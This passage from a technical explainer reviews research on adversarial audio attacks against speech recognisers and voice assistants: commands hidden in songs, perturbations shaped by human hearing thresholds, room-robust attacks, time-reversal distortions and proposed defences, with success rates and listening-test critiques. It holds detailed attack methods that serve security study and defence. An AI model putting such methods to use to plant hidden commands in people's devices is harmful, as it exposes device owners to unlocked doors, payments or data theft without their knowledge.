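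"Over the air" also has a limited meaning here. The sound travelled through a room, but the iPhone only recorded it, and Kaldi then received the finished recording. A real assistant has to detect its wake word, decide where the command begins and ends, and process the microphone's signal before the recogniser receives it. The group acknowledges that its setup was a "pseudo" device, used because they couldn't find a commercial one that ran Kaldi.

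### What the song contributes

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the song helps to form the command or only hides it. They ran the playback attack on a silent recording instead of a song. Kaldi recognised the result, but it sounded so much like the spoken command that anyone could have noticed the command. Then they subtracted an original song from its altered version and tested the perturbation alone, but the attack failed. They concluded that some sounds in the song combine with the perturbation to form the phonemes of the command.

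The silent recording also suggests that the added noise makes the result more like speech. That search started from silence and produced something close to speech, whereas the hidden commands for Sphinx had sounded like white noise. When the group increased the noise in the search, the altered songs became more similar to the spoken command and less similar to the original song, as measured by the correlation between their MFCCs, and Kaldi recognised them more often. The group expected that with enough noise people would recognise the command too, so an attacker has to choose between reliability and concealment.

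### What 204 listeners noticed

The group recruited 204 people on Mechanical Turk to find out whether listeners could hear the commands. Each listened to 26 altered clips of about 20 seconds, said whether they knew the song and whether anything was abnormal, and wrote down any words that differed from the lyrics.

| Clips | Knew the song | Noticed something abnormal | Recognised any of the command |
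|---|---|---|---|
| Soft music, file version | 13% | 15% | 0% |
| Rock, file version | 33% | 28% | 0% |
| Popular, file version | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| Rap, file version | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| Six songs, playback version | 19.5% | 65.2% | 0% |

None of the listeners identified any word of a command, even in the playback versions, where less than 1% thought they heard words other than the lyrics. That is a strong result given how loud those perturbations were. Listeners may perceive speech without being able to write down the words, as Lepori and Firestone later showed with the Sphinx commands, but the CommanderSong listeners also had music and often singing to distract them.

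Many listeners nevertheless noticed something wrong, including about two thirds with the playback versions. 40% thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or sounded like a radio, and only 2.2% attributed it to the song itself. The attack may therefore rely less on the noise being inaudible than on it having an innocent explanation. A slide from *Practical adversarial attack against speech recognition platforms*, a talk by Zhang, one of the researchers, illustrates this with a listener who thinks the music quality is not so good while a nearby device picks up a command to unlock the front door.

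The paper gives no results for unaltered songs, so the smaller percentages are hard to interpret. If 10% of people also call ordinary soft music abnormal when surveyed, the 15% would be weak evidence that listeners heard the alterations. The share who noticed something ranged from 6% to 41% across songs. Knowing the song did not obviously help, since 75% of the listeners knew "Lose Yourself" and only 14% noticed anything, whereas 14% knew "Gold" and 41% noticed something.

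Many listeners must also have skipped parts of the clips, possibly including the seconds that contained the command. Twenty-six 20-second clips last more than eight and a half minutes, but the group says the whole survey took five to six minutes. Each participant earned 30 cents, so they had little reason to listen again.

### From Kaldi to iFLYTEK and other recognisers

Yuan and colleagues next tested songs made for Kaldi on products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese company whose recogniser they could not inspect. They sent the playback versions as files to iFLYREC, an online transcription service, and played them to iFLYTEK Input, an app for dictating text on a phone.

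| Command | iFLYREC, as a file | iFLYTEK Input, through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the door" | 100% | 100% |
| "Good night" | 100% | 100% |
| "Airplane mode on" | 66% | 0% |

This went further than Houdini's examples with Google Voice, because a commercial recogniser output phrases the attackers had chosen. But the table covers only three commands of two or three words, and the 66% probably means the service got two of the three words right. The playback versions may also have transferred because they contained something close to real speech. Testing the quieter file versions on iFLYTEK could have helped settle this, but the group does not report such a test.

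They used the same app to test two ways of spreading a song. For YouTube, they repeated a five-second clip with the command "open the door" four times, uploaded it as a video and played it through a loudspeaker. The app recognised the command from up to half a metre away, so the perturbation had survived YouTube's processing. For radio, they broadcast a song at 103.4 MHz with a small transmitter and played it on an ordinary radio. The group reports that phones running WeChat with iFLYTEK's voice input always recognised the command, but does not say how many times they tried. In both tests the app only displayed the command as text and did not carry it out.

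DeepSpeech did not correctly transcribe the command in any of the songs the group tried. They then modified ten of these songs with Carlini and Wagner's program until DeepSpeech output the command too. Kaldi still recognised the commands when given the modified songs as audio files. A single recording can therefore fool two recognisers, but the attackers knew both models and attacked them in turn.

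The assistants named in the commands did not obey them either. In July 2019, Chen and colleagues played CommanderSong's altered songs to Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo. They tried two commands ten times each on every assistant, and none of the 80 plays worked, although the assistants obeyed the same commands every time when a synthetic voice spoke them. Sometimes a Google device recognised "Hey Google" in a song and woke, but the rest of the command failed. If the Echo does run Kaldi, its failure to respond suggests that a perturbation depends on the particular trained model and not just on the software. The same researchers attacked these assistants successfully only with a new method that also used the commercial systems' responses.

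### Adding noise and removing samples

Yuan and colleagues proposed two defences. In both, the recogniser transcribes a recording and then a slightly damaged copy of it. If the two texts differ, the device treats the recording as an attack.

The first defence, audio turbulence, adds noise to the copy. The group tested it with the command "open the door". With noise 15 decibels below the recording, the file version of the attack almost always failed and the recogniser still understood ordinary speech. The playback version kept working, as expected, because it was designed to withstand noise.

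The second defence, audio squeezing, lowers the number of samples per second. At 70% of the original rate, the attack's success rate was 0% for the file version and 8% for the playback version. A likely reason is that the lower rate removes the highest frequencies. For instance, going from 8,000 samples a second to 5,600 lowers the highest frequency a recording can contain from 4,000 Hz to 2,800 Hz, so any part of the perturbation above 2,800 Hz is lost.

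Recognition of ordinary speech fell to 91%. If the other 9% were commands whose transcripts changed, a device given 20 commands a day would reject almost two of them.

The group tested both defences only on songs that were not designed to evade them. The playback version had defeated audio turbulence because its search already included noise, and an attacker could include the lower sampling rate in the same way. Each step of the search would compute the pdf-ids for both the full recording and the reduced one, and try to match the command in both. This might require a louder perturbation, but Yuan and colleagues did not test it.

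## Perturbations shaped by the limits of hearing, 2018 and 2019

Carlini and Wagner had minimised the peak of a perturbation, and Yuan and colleagues had limited the change to each sample of a song. Both approaches treat equally large changes as equally noticeable, but people hear some far more easily than others. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter altered 100 recordings in two ways, each time making DeepSpeech output "open the door". The second method added more noise than the first, but mostly at frequencies where the speech covered it. The speech was 24.1 decibels stronger than the perturbation, compared with 27.9 for the first method, yet an automatic estimate of sound quality rated the second version higher, at 4.0 instead of 3.3 on a scale that ends at 4.5.

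### How one sound hides another

In a quiet place, people can hear sounds between 2,000 and 5,000 Hz at levels as low as −5 decibels, but very low-pitched and very high-pitched sounds need much more energy. The level at which a sound becomes audible is its hearing threshold. A louder sound raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, which is called frequency masking. A loud sound can also mask quieter sounds that follow it, because hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover, as *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) explains. It can even hide a quieter sound that comes just before it, though much less effectively. MP3 encoders use such thresholds to decide which parts of a recording they can discard.

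Qin and colleagues give formulas for frequency masking that measure distance between frequencies in Barks, a scale that divides the range of hearing into 24 bands. For a 70-decibel tone at 1,000 Hz, the masking threshold at that frequency is 61.6 decibels, 8.4 below the tone. The threshold falls by 27 decibels per Bark towards lower frequencies and by 27 − 0.37 × (70 − 40) = 15.9 decibels per Bark towards higher ones, so the tone masks more sound above its frequency than below it.

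| Frequency of the added sound | Distance from the tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 1.4 Barks below | 4 dB | 25 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 1.2 Barks above | 3 dB | 43 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 4.6 Barks above | 0 dB | 0 dB |

By these figures, an added sound of 40 decibels at 1,200 Hz would be inaudible, but people could hear one of 10 decibels at 2,000 Hz, even though it has a thousandth of the power. An attacker who minimises power would therefore choose the audible sound.

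The thresholds also depend on the playback volume, which the attacker must guess. Qin's group treats the strongest component of a recording as 96 decibels. If the tone at 1,000 Hz has that level, the same formulas allow 59 decibels of added sound at 2,000 Hz. If the listener then turns the volume down by 26 decibels, the tone drops to 70 decibels and the added sound to 33, but the threshold at 2,000 Hz drops to 0, so the added sound becomes audible.

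### Placing the target in the recording

Schönherr and colleagues applied masking to an attack on Kaldi in 2018. They had trained the recogniser on more than 80 hours of sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a dictionary of over 100,000 words. Like Yuan's group, they first needed a target for Kaldi's network in every frame. Yuan's group had taken its targets and their timing from a recording of the command.

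Many sequences of HMM states lead to the same text, so Schönherr's group used forced alignment to choose the one that best suited the carrier. Engineers normally use this procedure to label training data. Given a recording and its transcript, it finds the most probable way to divide the frames among the transcript's states. The attackers gave it the carrier with the target phrase in place of the correct transcript. If the target contains an "s" and the speaker produces a hiss at a suitable moment, the procedure tends to put the "s" there, so the perturbation has less to change. When no alignment existed, the group divided the frames equally among the states.

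The group tested forced alignment on 70 recordings, using 500 steps of gradient descent and the hearing thresholds. When they divided the frames equally instead, the word error rate against the target was 64.29%. Forced alignment reduced it to 36.43% and also lowered the audible noise. The program computes the alignment only once, from the unaltered carrier, so it cannot move a sound to an easier place afterwards, as the CTC attack on DeepSpeech can.

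### Scaling the gradient by what people can hear

Kaldi's features in this attack were the logarithms of the energy at each frequency. The group computed these features in four layers added to the front of the network, which in turn fade the ends of each frame, take the Fourier transform, square its magnitude and take the logarithm. They could then propagate the gradient back to the audio samples, as in the attack on DeepSpeech.

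The extra layers also give the attacker a place to apply the hearing thresholds. Just after the Fourier transform, the gradient has a separate value for each frequency in each frame, and so do the thresholds. The program can therefore reduce the change wherever people would notice it. For each point it computes

Φ = H − D

Here H is the hearing threshold, computed from the carrier with MP3's masking model, and D is the size of the change so far, both in decibels. Φ is the room left before the change becomes audible. The program adds a margin λ to Φ, sets negative results to zero and rescales all the results to between 0 and 1. It rescales H to the same range and multiplies the gradient by both rescaled values.

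Suppose the thresholds in a recording range from 0 to 50 decibels, no point has more than 30 decibels of room, and at least one point is so far over its threshold that even the margin leaves it none. Three other points might then look like this:

| Threshold H | Change so far D | Room left Φ | Factor for λ = 0 | Factor for λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB | 1 | 1 |
| 30 dB | 25 dB | 5 dB | 0.10 | 0.30 |
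| 30 dB | 40 dB | −10 dB | 0 | 0.12 |

With no margin, the third point stops changing because it is already over the threshold, but with a margin of 20 decibels it keeps changing slowly. The thresholds guide the search but do not strictly limit the result, because a step can overshoot and a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

### Success at each margin

The group varied λ on 72 speech recordings and 70 pieces of music, with the same target text for all. The last two columns give the average amount by which the perturbation exceeded the hearing threshold, counting points below the threshold as zero. (The formula printed for this average has the opposite sign, but the group's description and results fit only this reading.)

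| Margin λ | Word error rate, speech | Word error rate, music | Excess, speech | Excess, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 1.04% | 10.11 dB | 4.92 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 8.16% | 6.67 dB | 3.92 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 13.89% | 6.53 dB | 3.56 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 22.74% | 5.88 dB | 3.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 31.77% | 5.49 dB | 3.39 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 60.07% | 4.70 dB | 2.98 dB |
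| 0 dB | 138.21% | 77.08% | 3.05 dB | 2.02 dB |

These results are for 500 steps. Using the thresholds clearly reduces the audible noise, but even the strictest setting leaves some. An average excess of 3.05 decibels could mean that 30% of the points are about 10 decibels too loud.

The success rate in the paper's abstract, "in up to 98% of cases", comes from a different test. For each of 100 speech recordings, the group drew a target at random from 120 texts, rejecting pairs with more than six phonemes per second of audio. They ran the attack until Kaldi's output matched the target exactly or the attack reached 5,000 steps. With a margin of 40 decibels, it failed on two of the 100 recordings. The worst result was nine failures in 100, for music with no margin. An attacker can thus succeed under the strictest setting by running more steps, but each step can add noise. The group recommends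 a larger margin and no more than 500 steps.

At that number of steps, a ten-second recording took less than two minutes on an ordinary six-core processor, whereas CommanderSong had needed one to two hours on a graphics card. The word error rate was lowest when the target phrase had at most about four phonemes per second of carrier audio. At that rate, one of the group's targets, "deactivate security camera and unlock front door", would need a carrier of around ten seconds because it has about 40 phonemes.

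### Two listening tests in a soundproofed chamber

In the first test, 22 non-native English speakers listened to 21 clips through headphones and wrote down what they heard. Nine clips were original sentences, nine were altered with margins of 0, 20 or 40 decibels, and three contained only the perturbation. The listeners made errors in 12.59% of the words in the original clips and 12.61% in the altered ones. Nobody wrote down a target phrase, and nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation alone.

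Schönherr and colleagues corrected the answers by hand before scoring them. In their published example, they replaced a listener's "XXX" with the company name "Pope and Talbot". Such generous corrections lower both measured error rates but probably don't affect the comparison between them.

The test shows that listeners could still understand the speech but could not make out the target. Nobody asked them about noise, so it does not show whether they noticed any. It also included no clips made without the hearing thresholds, so it cannot show that the thresholds helped. Listeners had likewise failed to recognise any commands in CommanderSong, which Yuan's group made without a model of hearing.

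The second test compared sound quality. Thirty people took part, three of whom the group excluded. They heard an original recording and then rated several versions of it from 0 to 100, including the unlabelled original, an altered version made without hearing thresholds, and versions made with them. The test used three recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. Listeners almost always gave the unlabelled original 100 points and rated the version without thresholds lowest. The versions with thresholds scored significantly higher, but they often scored above 80 and close to the original for only one recording, of birdsong. For the other eight, listeners could usually tell that something was wrong.

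The group points out that a victim would not normally have the original for comparison. But the clips were easier than average, because the group used only those that had succeeded within 500 steps. Few speech clips with no margin can have succeeded that quickly, given their average error rate of 138%.

### Sound that only the recogniser uses

The attack relies on Kaldi responding to sound that people can't hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the attack, tested this by deleting everything below the hearing threshold from ordinary recordings. Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, so it had been using some of the deleted sound. When they trained Kaldi on filtered recordings and also removed frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 Hz, the error rate was 6.10%. The inaudible sound was therefore hardly necessary for recognition. The original attack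 failed completely against this version of Kaldi.

The group then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. The attack again succeeded for all 50 speech recordings, but with more noise. The speech was on average only 3.4 decibels stronger than the perturbation, compared with 8.7 for the hidden attack on ordinary Kaldi. With the filter's threshold raised by 12 decibels, the attack succeeded for only two of the 50 recordings. The figure the group highlights, 24.33 decibels of additional noise, comes from those two. In a listening test with 355 people, the perturbations against the filtered recogniser were significantly easier to notice.

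For comparison, the group also repeated the 2018 attack on ordinary Kaldi, with "send secret financial report" as the target. Without hearing thresholds, it succeeded for all 50 speech recordings, all 50 of birdsong and 45 of 50 pieces of music. With thresholds, it succeeded for 37 of speech, 5 of birdsong and 3 of music. These results complicate Schönherr and colleagues' earlier advice to hide commands in music or birdsong because such carriers have no words to suppress. Birdsong may do poorly with thresholds because it leaves much of the spectrum empty, so it can't mask noise added there. The music result is harder to explain, and the two studies used different clips and settings.

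### Reshaping a perturbation that already works

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser that uses neither an HMM nor CTC. Its network has an encoder, which turns the recording into a series of summaries, and a decoder, which writes the text piece by piece. Before writing each piece, the decoder gives every summary a weight, which determines the parts of the recording it draws on. Because this mechanism, called attention, is part of the recogniser, the attacker needs no forced alignment. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the decoder gives to each correct next piece.

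The search has two stages. The first, of 1,000 steps, works much like the program for DeepSpeech, with a falling limit on the largest change to any sample. The second removes the limit and runs for another 4,000 steps, minimising

loss for the target + α · average over frequencies of max(level of perturbation − threshold, 0)

The second term is a hinge, which is zero for any sound under the threshold. With the thresholds from the table for the 1,000 Hz tone, suppose the perturbation has 30 decibels at 800 Hz, 40 at 1,200 Hz and 10 at 2,000 Hz. The hinge values are then 5, 0 and 10, so the search reduces the sounds at 800 and 2,000 Hz but not the loudest one, at 1,200 Hz.

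The constant α starts at 0.05. The program raises α by a fifth every 20 steps if the attack works, and lowers it by a fifth every 50 steps if the attack fails. The group needed the first stage because they found it too difficult to push a large perturbation under the threshold while still fooling Lingvo.

The attack succeeded on all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings tested, with sentences of similar length from the same collection as targets. In one example, Lingvo transcribed a sentence about a woman's "proper duties" as one that begins "old will is a fine fellow but poor and helpless". Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered sentences without a mistake.

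Szurley and Kolter used a smoother penalty against DeepSpeech. They multiplied the power of the perturbation at each frequency by 10^(−0.06 × threshold), so a sound where the threshold is 0 decibels counts about 380 times as much as an equally strong one where the threshold is 43 decibels. This penalty never reaches zero, so the search keeps reducing sounds that are already inaudible. Its practical advantage is that the program can compute all the weights once and then work directly on the samples.

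### Automatic measures of sound quality

They judged their results by PESQ, the automatic measure that had given the noisier version a higher score. PESQ compares an altered recording with the original and predicts how people would rate the altered one, from 0.5 for poor to 4.5 for excellent. They increased the weight of the penalty until DeepSpeech no longer output the target exactly, and the score rose almost to the maximum. They concluded that the attack was "virtually imperceptible to listeners", although they had not run a listening test.

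Engineers developed PESQ to assess telephone networks and speech encoders. It contains its own model of hearing, and a perturbation designed to fit one such model may score well on another even if people can hear it. *FoolHD* (2020), which describes an attack on speaker identification, adds a measure that depends more directly on human judgement. A neural network trained on people's opinions of how similar two clips sound turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the measure adds up the differences between the lists. But the clips people judged may not resemble an attacker's. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), the researchers considered technical measures insufficient on their own and asked 25 colleagues and friends to listen.

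### What listeners heard in the Lingvo recordings

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded three. Each participant took part in one of three 20-question experiments and could replay the clips. The first experiment played a single clip and asked whether it contained any background noise. The second played two versions and asked which sounded more natural. The third asked whether two clips were identical. For comparison, Qin's group made perturbations for the same phrases with Carlini and Wagner's method.

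They later repeated the experiments with perturbations designed to survive playback in a room, which fill the last two rows.

| Clip | Heard noise | Preferred the original to it | Judged it different from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 19% (6% in the repeat) | – | 15% |
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 66% | 82% | 76% |
| Reshaped under the threshold | 23% | 66% | 24% |
| Made for rooms | 100% | 97% | 95% |
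| Made for rooms, then reshaped | 83% | 89% | 71% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that people who hear only the altered file, as most victims would, do not find it noisier than a clean one. The claim that people cannot hear the perturbation at all is too strong. Listeners in the second experiment chose the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they heard a difference in about a third of the comparisons.

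The group asked participants to wear headphones but could not check what equipment they used or how well they heard. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that, for this reason, claims of imperceptibility need to be tested in a soundproofed chamber with controlled headphones. Schönherr's group had both, and their listeners usually noticed the changes, though in a different attack on a different recogniser. The Lingvo study also used only readings from audiobooks, so its results don't apply to music or birdsong.

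### Simulated rooms

The reshaped perturbations never worked once Qin's group added echo, and neither did those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. To compute more robust ones, the group used a simulator that treats the walls of a room as mirrors. Each reflection reaches the microphone as if it came from another loudspeaker behind the wall, so the simulator can work out its delay and strength from the size of the room and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. If the only echo arrives 80 samples late at 40% strength, the microphone records

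recorded sample n = x(n) + 0.4 · x(n − 80)

A real room adds many such echoes. The group generated 1,000 random rooms for the search and 100 others for testing. They used expectation over transformations, the method Carlini and Wagner had used against noise, and drew a new room at each step. They first looked for a small perturbation that worked in one random room. Then they raised the limit on each sample by 300 or 400 units and continued until the perturbation worked in ten random rooms at once.

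The final stage restored the masking penalty. The group computed it from the recording without echo, because a room changes the speech and the perturbation in the same way. If an echo strengthens both by 3 decibels at some frequency, a perturbation that the speech masks in the file should mostly stay masked in the room.

They tested 100 recordings in the simulated rooms:

| Recording | Transcripts exactly right | Word error rate |
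|---|---|---|
| Original speech, scored against its own text | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Limit raised by 300 units | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Limit raised by 400 units | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Limit raised by 300 units, then reshaped | 49.65% | 22.98% |

The echo also makes ordinary speech much harder to recognise, so a success rate of around 50% for whole sentences is considerable. However, reshaping worked for only 81% of the robust recordings, and the others no longer fooled Lingvo in enough rooms. If the 49.65% figure excludes those, the success rate over all the recordings is closer to 40%.

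The perturbation loses most of its concealment, because it needs more energy to survive echo than the speech can mask. In the repeat of the listening study, 83% of answers reported noise in the reshaped room version, compared with 6% for clean speech. The clean figure had been 19% in the earlier study, and the group suspects that obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner. Masking still helped, since listeners judged the reshaped version less distorted than the unshaped one 91% of the time.

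These tests took place entirely in software. The software simulated echo but not a loudspeaker or microphone, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings did not yet fully work over the air. *Imperio*'s attack on Kaldi, which can also use hearing thresholds, worked in real rooms.

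## Attacks on feature extraction alone, 2019

The attacks on DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo each needed the weights of the model they targeted, and the resulting sounds have mostly failed on other models. But recognisers with very different models tend to compute similar features, which leave out phase. If a change to the sound disappears during feature extraction, it shouldn't matter which model comes next. Abdullah and colleagues at the University of Florida based the hidden commands in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks* on this argument, and wrote in the slides for their talk that the model does not matter.

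### Four ways to spoil a recording

The attacker starts with a clear recording that the recogniser already transcribes correctly and applies one or more of four changes.

The most successful change was to cut the recording into very short windows and reverse the samples in each. A recogniser might still transcribe the result correctly if it uses only the sizes of the Fourier terms, because reversing a frame doesn't change them. For example, the Fourier transform of the frame 1, 2, 3, 4 has four terms, each a complex number a + bi with a size of √(a² + b²). The sizes are 10, √8, 2 and √8, and they are the same for the reversed frame 4, 3, 2, 1.

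| Term | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Size in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 + 2i | 2 − 2i | 2.83 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 − 2i | 2 + 2i | 2.83 |

Reversing the samples in a frame can change the phases of its frequency components but not their magnitudes, because a sine wave played backwards keeps its frequency and amplitude. MFCCs depend only on the magnitudes, so the original and reversed frames give the same coefficients.

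This is exact only when the reversed window spans the whole frame. The attack used windows of about 1 to 3.4 milliseconds, and a frame lasts 20 milliseconds or more, so each frame contains several reversed pieces that no longer fit together. By the same arithmetic, a 700 Hz tone reversed in 1-millisecond windows turns mainly into tones at 300 and 1,300 Hz. The strongest new tone can be up to 500 Hz from the original with 1-millisecond windows, but only about 150 Hz with 3.4-millisecond windows. Shorter windows therefore distort the features more, which fits the group's finding that no recogniser transcribed a command with windows shorter than 1 millisecond.

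Another change randomises the phase directly. The attacker takes the Fourier transform of a window, replaces each term with a random complex number of the same magnitude (3 + 4i could become 5, or 4 − 3i) and transforms the result back into sound. This worked less often than reversal, and the group thinks that is because the attacker has to guess how the recogniser sets up its own Fourier transform.

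The attacker can also add loud sine waves above 8,000 Hz, which recognisers usually filter out before feature extraction but people still hear. Finally, the attacker can speed up the command by leaving out samples, as long as the recogniser still transcribes it correctly.

### Does it sound like noise?

Abdullah and colleagues argue that people hear discontinuous sound as noise, and reversal creates a jump wherever two windows meet. According to *Temporal Resolution Needed for Auditory Communication*, listeners clearly hear such abrupt jumps as clicks, whose energy spreads across the whole spectrum. Windows of 1 millisecond produce a thousand jumps a second.

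However, noisy speech can still be intelligible, and psychologists have studied speech reversed in short windows for decades. In *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*, Ueda, Nakajima and colleagues (2017) tested 117 native speakers of English, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Listeners understood almost everything when the windows were shorter than 45 milliseconds, and still understood half the syllables at around 66 to 82 milliseconds. *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* attributes this to the overall rise and fall in loudness, which short reversed windows largely preserve. If the trend continued down to 1-millisecond windows, the hidden commands would be easy to understand.

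There is reason to doubt that it continues that far. Ueda and colleagues used windows of at least 20 milliseconds and faded the edges in and out. At that length, reversal moves the strongest part of a tone by 25 Hz at most, which hardly alters a vowel, whereas a shift of several hundred hertz could turn it into a different one. *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2* tested windows as short as 10 milliseconds, still about three times the longest window in the attack's playback tests. These studies don't settle the question, so the attackers would have needed their own listening test.

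They chose not to run a listening test. They objected that Carlini and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers differed in age, first language, hearing and equipment, and said that a small study of their own would amount to "merely reporting anecdotes". They relied instead on weak evidence, citing research on hearing and comparing spectrograms, in which their audio had more energy at high frequencies than a 2016 hidden command. Lepori and Firestone found that people perceive more than they report in transcription tests, but that is a reason to use a more sensitive test rather than none.

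By the masking formulas that Qin and colleagues used, a tone at 8,000 Hz hides practically nothing below 4,000 Hz, where most of the information in speech lies. This is another gap in the group's claim that the added high-frequency tones can mask the command. The group also suggests, more plausibly, that the tones distract people, or are so unpleasant that people turn the volume down and no longer hear the speech either.

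### Twelve systems, one recipe

The group tested ten speech recognisers and two services that identify speakers. Seven of the twelve were proprietary: recognisers from Google, Microsoft (Bing), IBM, Houndify and Wit.ai, and Microsoft's two Azure speaker services. The other five were open-source recognisers, including Sphinx, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and Kaldi with both GMMs and a neural network.

The group tested most of the recognisers on "pay money", "run browser", "open the door" and "turn on the computer", but used only the first two for Sphinx. Intel's version of DeepSpeech could not transcribe these commands even from clear recordings, so the group tested it on short phrases from its training data, such as "very well". They left out wake phrases like "OK Google" for all the recognisers. Assistants are specially tuned to detect these phrases, so including them would have made the attack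 look stronger.

The paper reports a success rate of 100% for every phrase, meaning that each system accepted at least one distorted version of it, with every word right apart from minor spelling mistakes. About 80% of the individual samples of the four commands worked. In total, the group produced some 20,000 distorted recordings that the recognisers transcribed correctly.

Finding a distorted command that worked took little effort because the attacker only had to vary the window length. Shorter windows make the audio sound worse, and if a command works with one window length, it also works with all longer ones. The attacker makes ten versions, starting at 1 millisecond and adding half a millisecond each time, and submits them until one succeeds. For the proprietary systems this took fewer than ten queries. Where queries were unlimited, the researchers also distorted each word separately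 and tried the combinations, since a recogniser may tolerate more distortion in "pay" than in "money".

They played the audio through a loudspeaker on a conference table, recorded it with a microphone about 30 centimetres away, and gave the recordings to seven of the recognisers.

| Recogniser | Recognised after playback | Shortest window |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 4 of 4 | 3.36 ms |
| Google | 4 of 4 | 1.47 ms |
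| Houndify | 3 of 4 | 1.00 ms |
| IBM | 3 of 4 | 2.42 ms |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 15 of 15 | 2.00 ms |
| Kaldi with neural network | 4 of 4 | 1.00 ms, also sped up |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 | 1.94 ms |

In total, 35 of 39 recordings worked, a good result for sounds that nobody had adjusted to the equipment. Kaldi's neural version failed on all of the most distorted commands, which the group tried first, but it worked with milder ones. They repeated the Google test in a lab cubicle with an iMac as the loudspeaker, a Nexus 6 phone as the microphone and white noise at 55 decibels. They report that the attack worked with both sets of equipment but give no separate count for the second. As with CommanderSong, the recognisers received finished recordings, so no assistant carried out a command.

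The speaker services accepted the distorted recordings too. The group enrolled sixteen people in the identification service and made ten distorted recordings for each of six of them. The service attributed all sixty to the right person. This partly answers a question from 2016 about whether a hidden command could get past a device that responds only to its owner's voice. But the attacker needs a recording of the owner, and for the verification service it must contain the phrase that the service requests. Anyone with such a recording could play it undistorted, so the distortion only helps to hide what it says.

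These tests support the claim that the method transfers between systems, because the same few operations worked on GMMs, neural networks and unknown commercial models. They are weaker evidence that any individual sound transfers, since the group searched for a separate command for each system. Given the effect of window length, a command made with the longest window in the table might well work on the other recognisers, but the group does not report trying it.

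They also cite DeepSpeech as proof that the attack works on a system with no fixed feature extraction. But Mozilla's version did compute MFCCs, as Carlini and Wagner's attack program shows, so it used fixed feature extraction like the other systems. A recogniser that learned its own features from the raw waveform would have been a better test, because nothing would force it to ignore phase.

### What had changed since 2015

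Vaidya and colleagues' audio mangler relied on the same gap between features and sound. Both methods start from a recording of the command, require no knowledge of the model and produce a candidate quickly. But the mangler's coarse settings also removed information the recogniser uses, whereas the 2019 changes mostly scramble what feature extraction discards and are meant to preserve the rest.

This removes most of the manual work, because the attacker can lengthen the window until the system recognises the command instead of adjusting four settings by hand. Someone still had to pick the worst-sounding of the last ten or so candidates by ear. That person knew the phrase, so the priming that may have misled Carlini's group with "call 911" could have affected the choice.

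The commands were also still audible. An owner would hear a harsh noise, possibly with a painful whine, from a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from the device, but the group assumed that the owner would not recognise it as a command. A standard voice detector found the speech in all 36 of the recordings they tested. They presented this as an advantage for the attack, because a recogniser that discards everything except speech would let the commands through. They considered it a more promising defence to check whether a sound comes from a loudspeaker, for instance by looking for very low frequencies that human voices lack, though such a check might also reject real users.

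### Speech that people understand and recognisers don't

Later in 2019, several of the same researchers tried to do the reverse in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), altering speech so that a recogniser would get it wrong but a person could still understand it. They wanted to help a dissident whose government automatically transcribes phone calls and searches the text for keywords. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed an altered "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

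The attack is untargeted. It breaks the recording down into its frequencies, deletes those weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the recording from the rest. Suppose a sound has four components with sizes 10, 6, 2 and 1. A threshold of 3 deletes the last two, which hold 5 of the 141 units of power, or 3.5%. If the recogniser still gets the word right, the attacker raises the threshold. If it fails, the attacker lowers the threshold to restore some quality. By halving the range each time, the attacker can find a good value among 1,000 possibilities in about ten queries, and the group allowed no more than 15. They also tried singular spectrum analysis, which splits a recording into patterns derived from the recording itself instead of fixed waves.

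Unlike the hidden commands, this attack changes the features. According to the group, it works because recognisers have learned to depend on weak parts of speech that people ignore. If so, the attack should also work on other recognisers because they share this dependence, not because they compute features in the same way.

They tested it on the 1,000 most common English words with Sphinx, DeepSpeech, Wit.ai and two Google models, one of them for phone calls. Every recogniser eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong, at a distortion still below the average for GSM, the speech encoding of older mobile networks. The group took that average as a cautious limit for what people can understand. White noise caused errors in only 35% of 100 test words and ruined the sound quality.

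In whole sentences, deleting half the components in a single phoneme, about 31 milliseconds of sound, could cause errors in several words. Google transcribed "the emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple". The group scored the overlap between the words in the transcripts before and after the change, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same words). The average was 0.78 for Google's ordinary model and 0.36 for Wit.ai. Vowels were the most vulnerable phonemes.

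The group estimated transfer between recognisers less directly. They counted how many recordings were at least as distorted as the second system required on average, and did not play one system's recordings to another. On that basis, they give a 42% to 87% chance that a word altered to fool Google's phone model would also fool another recogniser, but only a 3% chance for transfer from DeepSpeech to the phone model.

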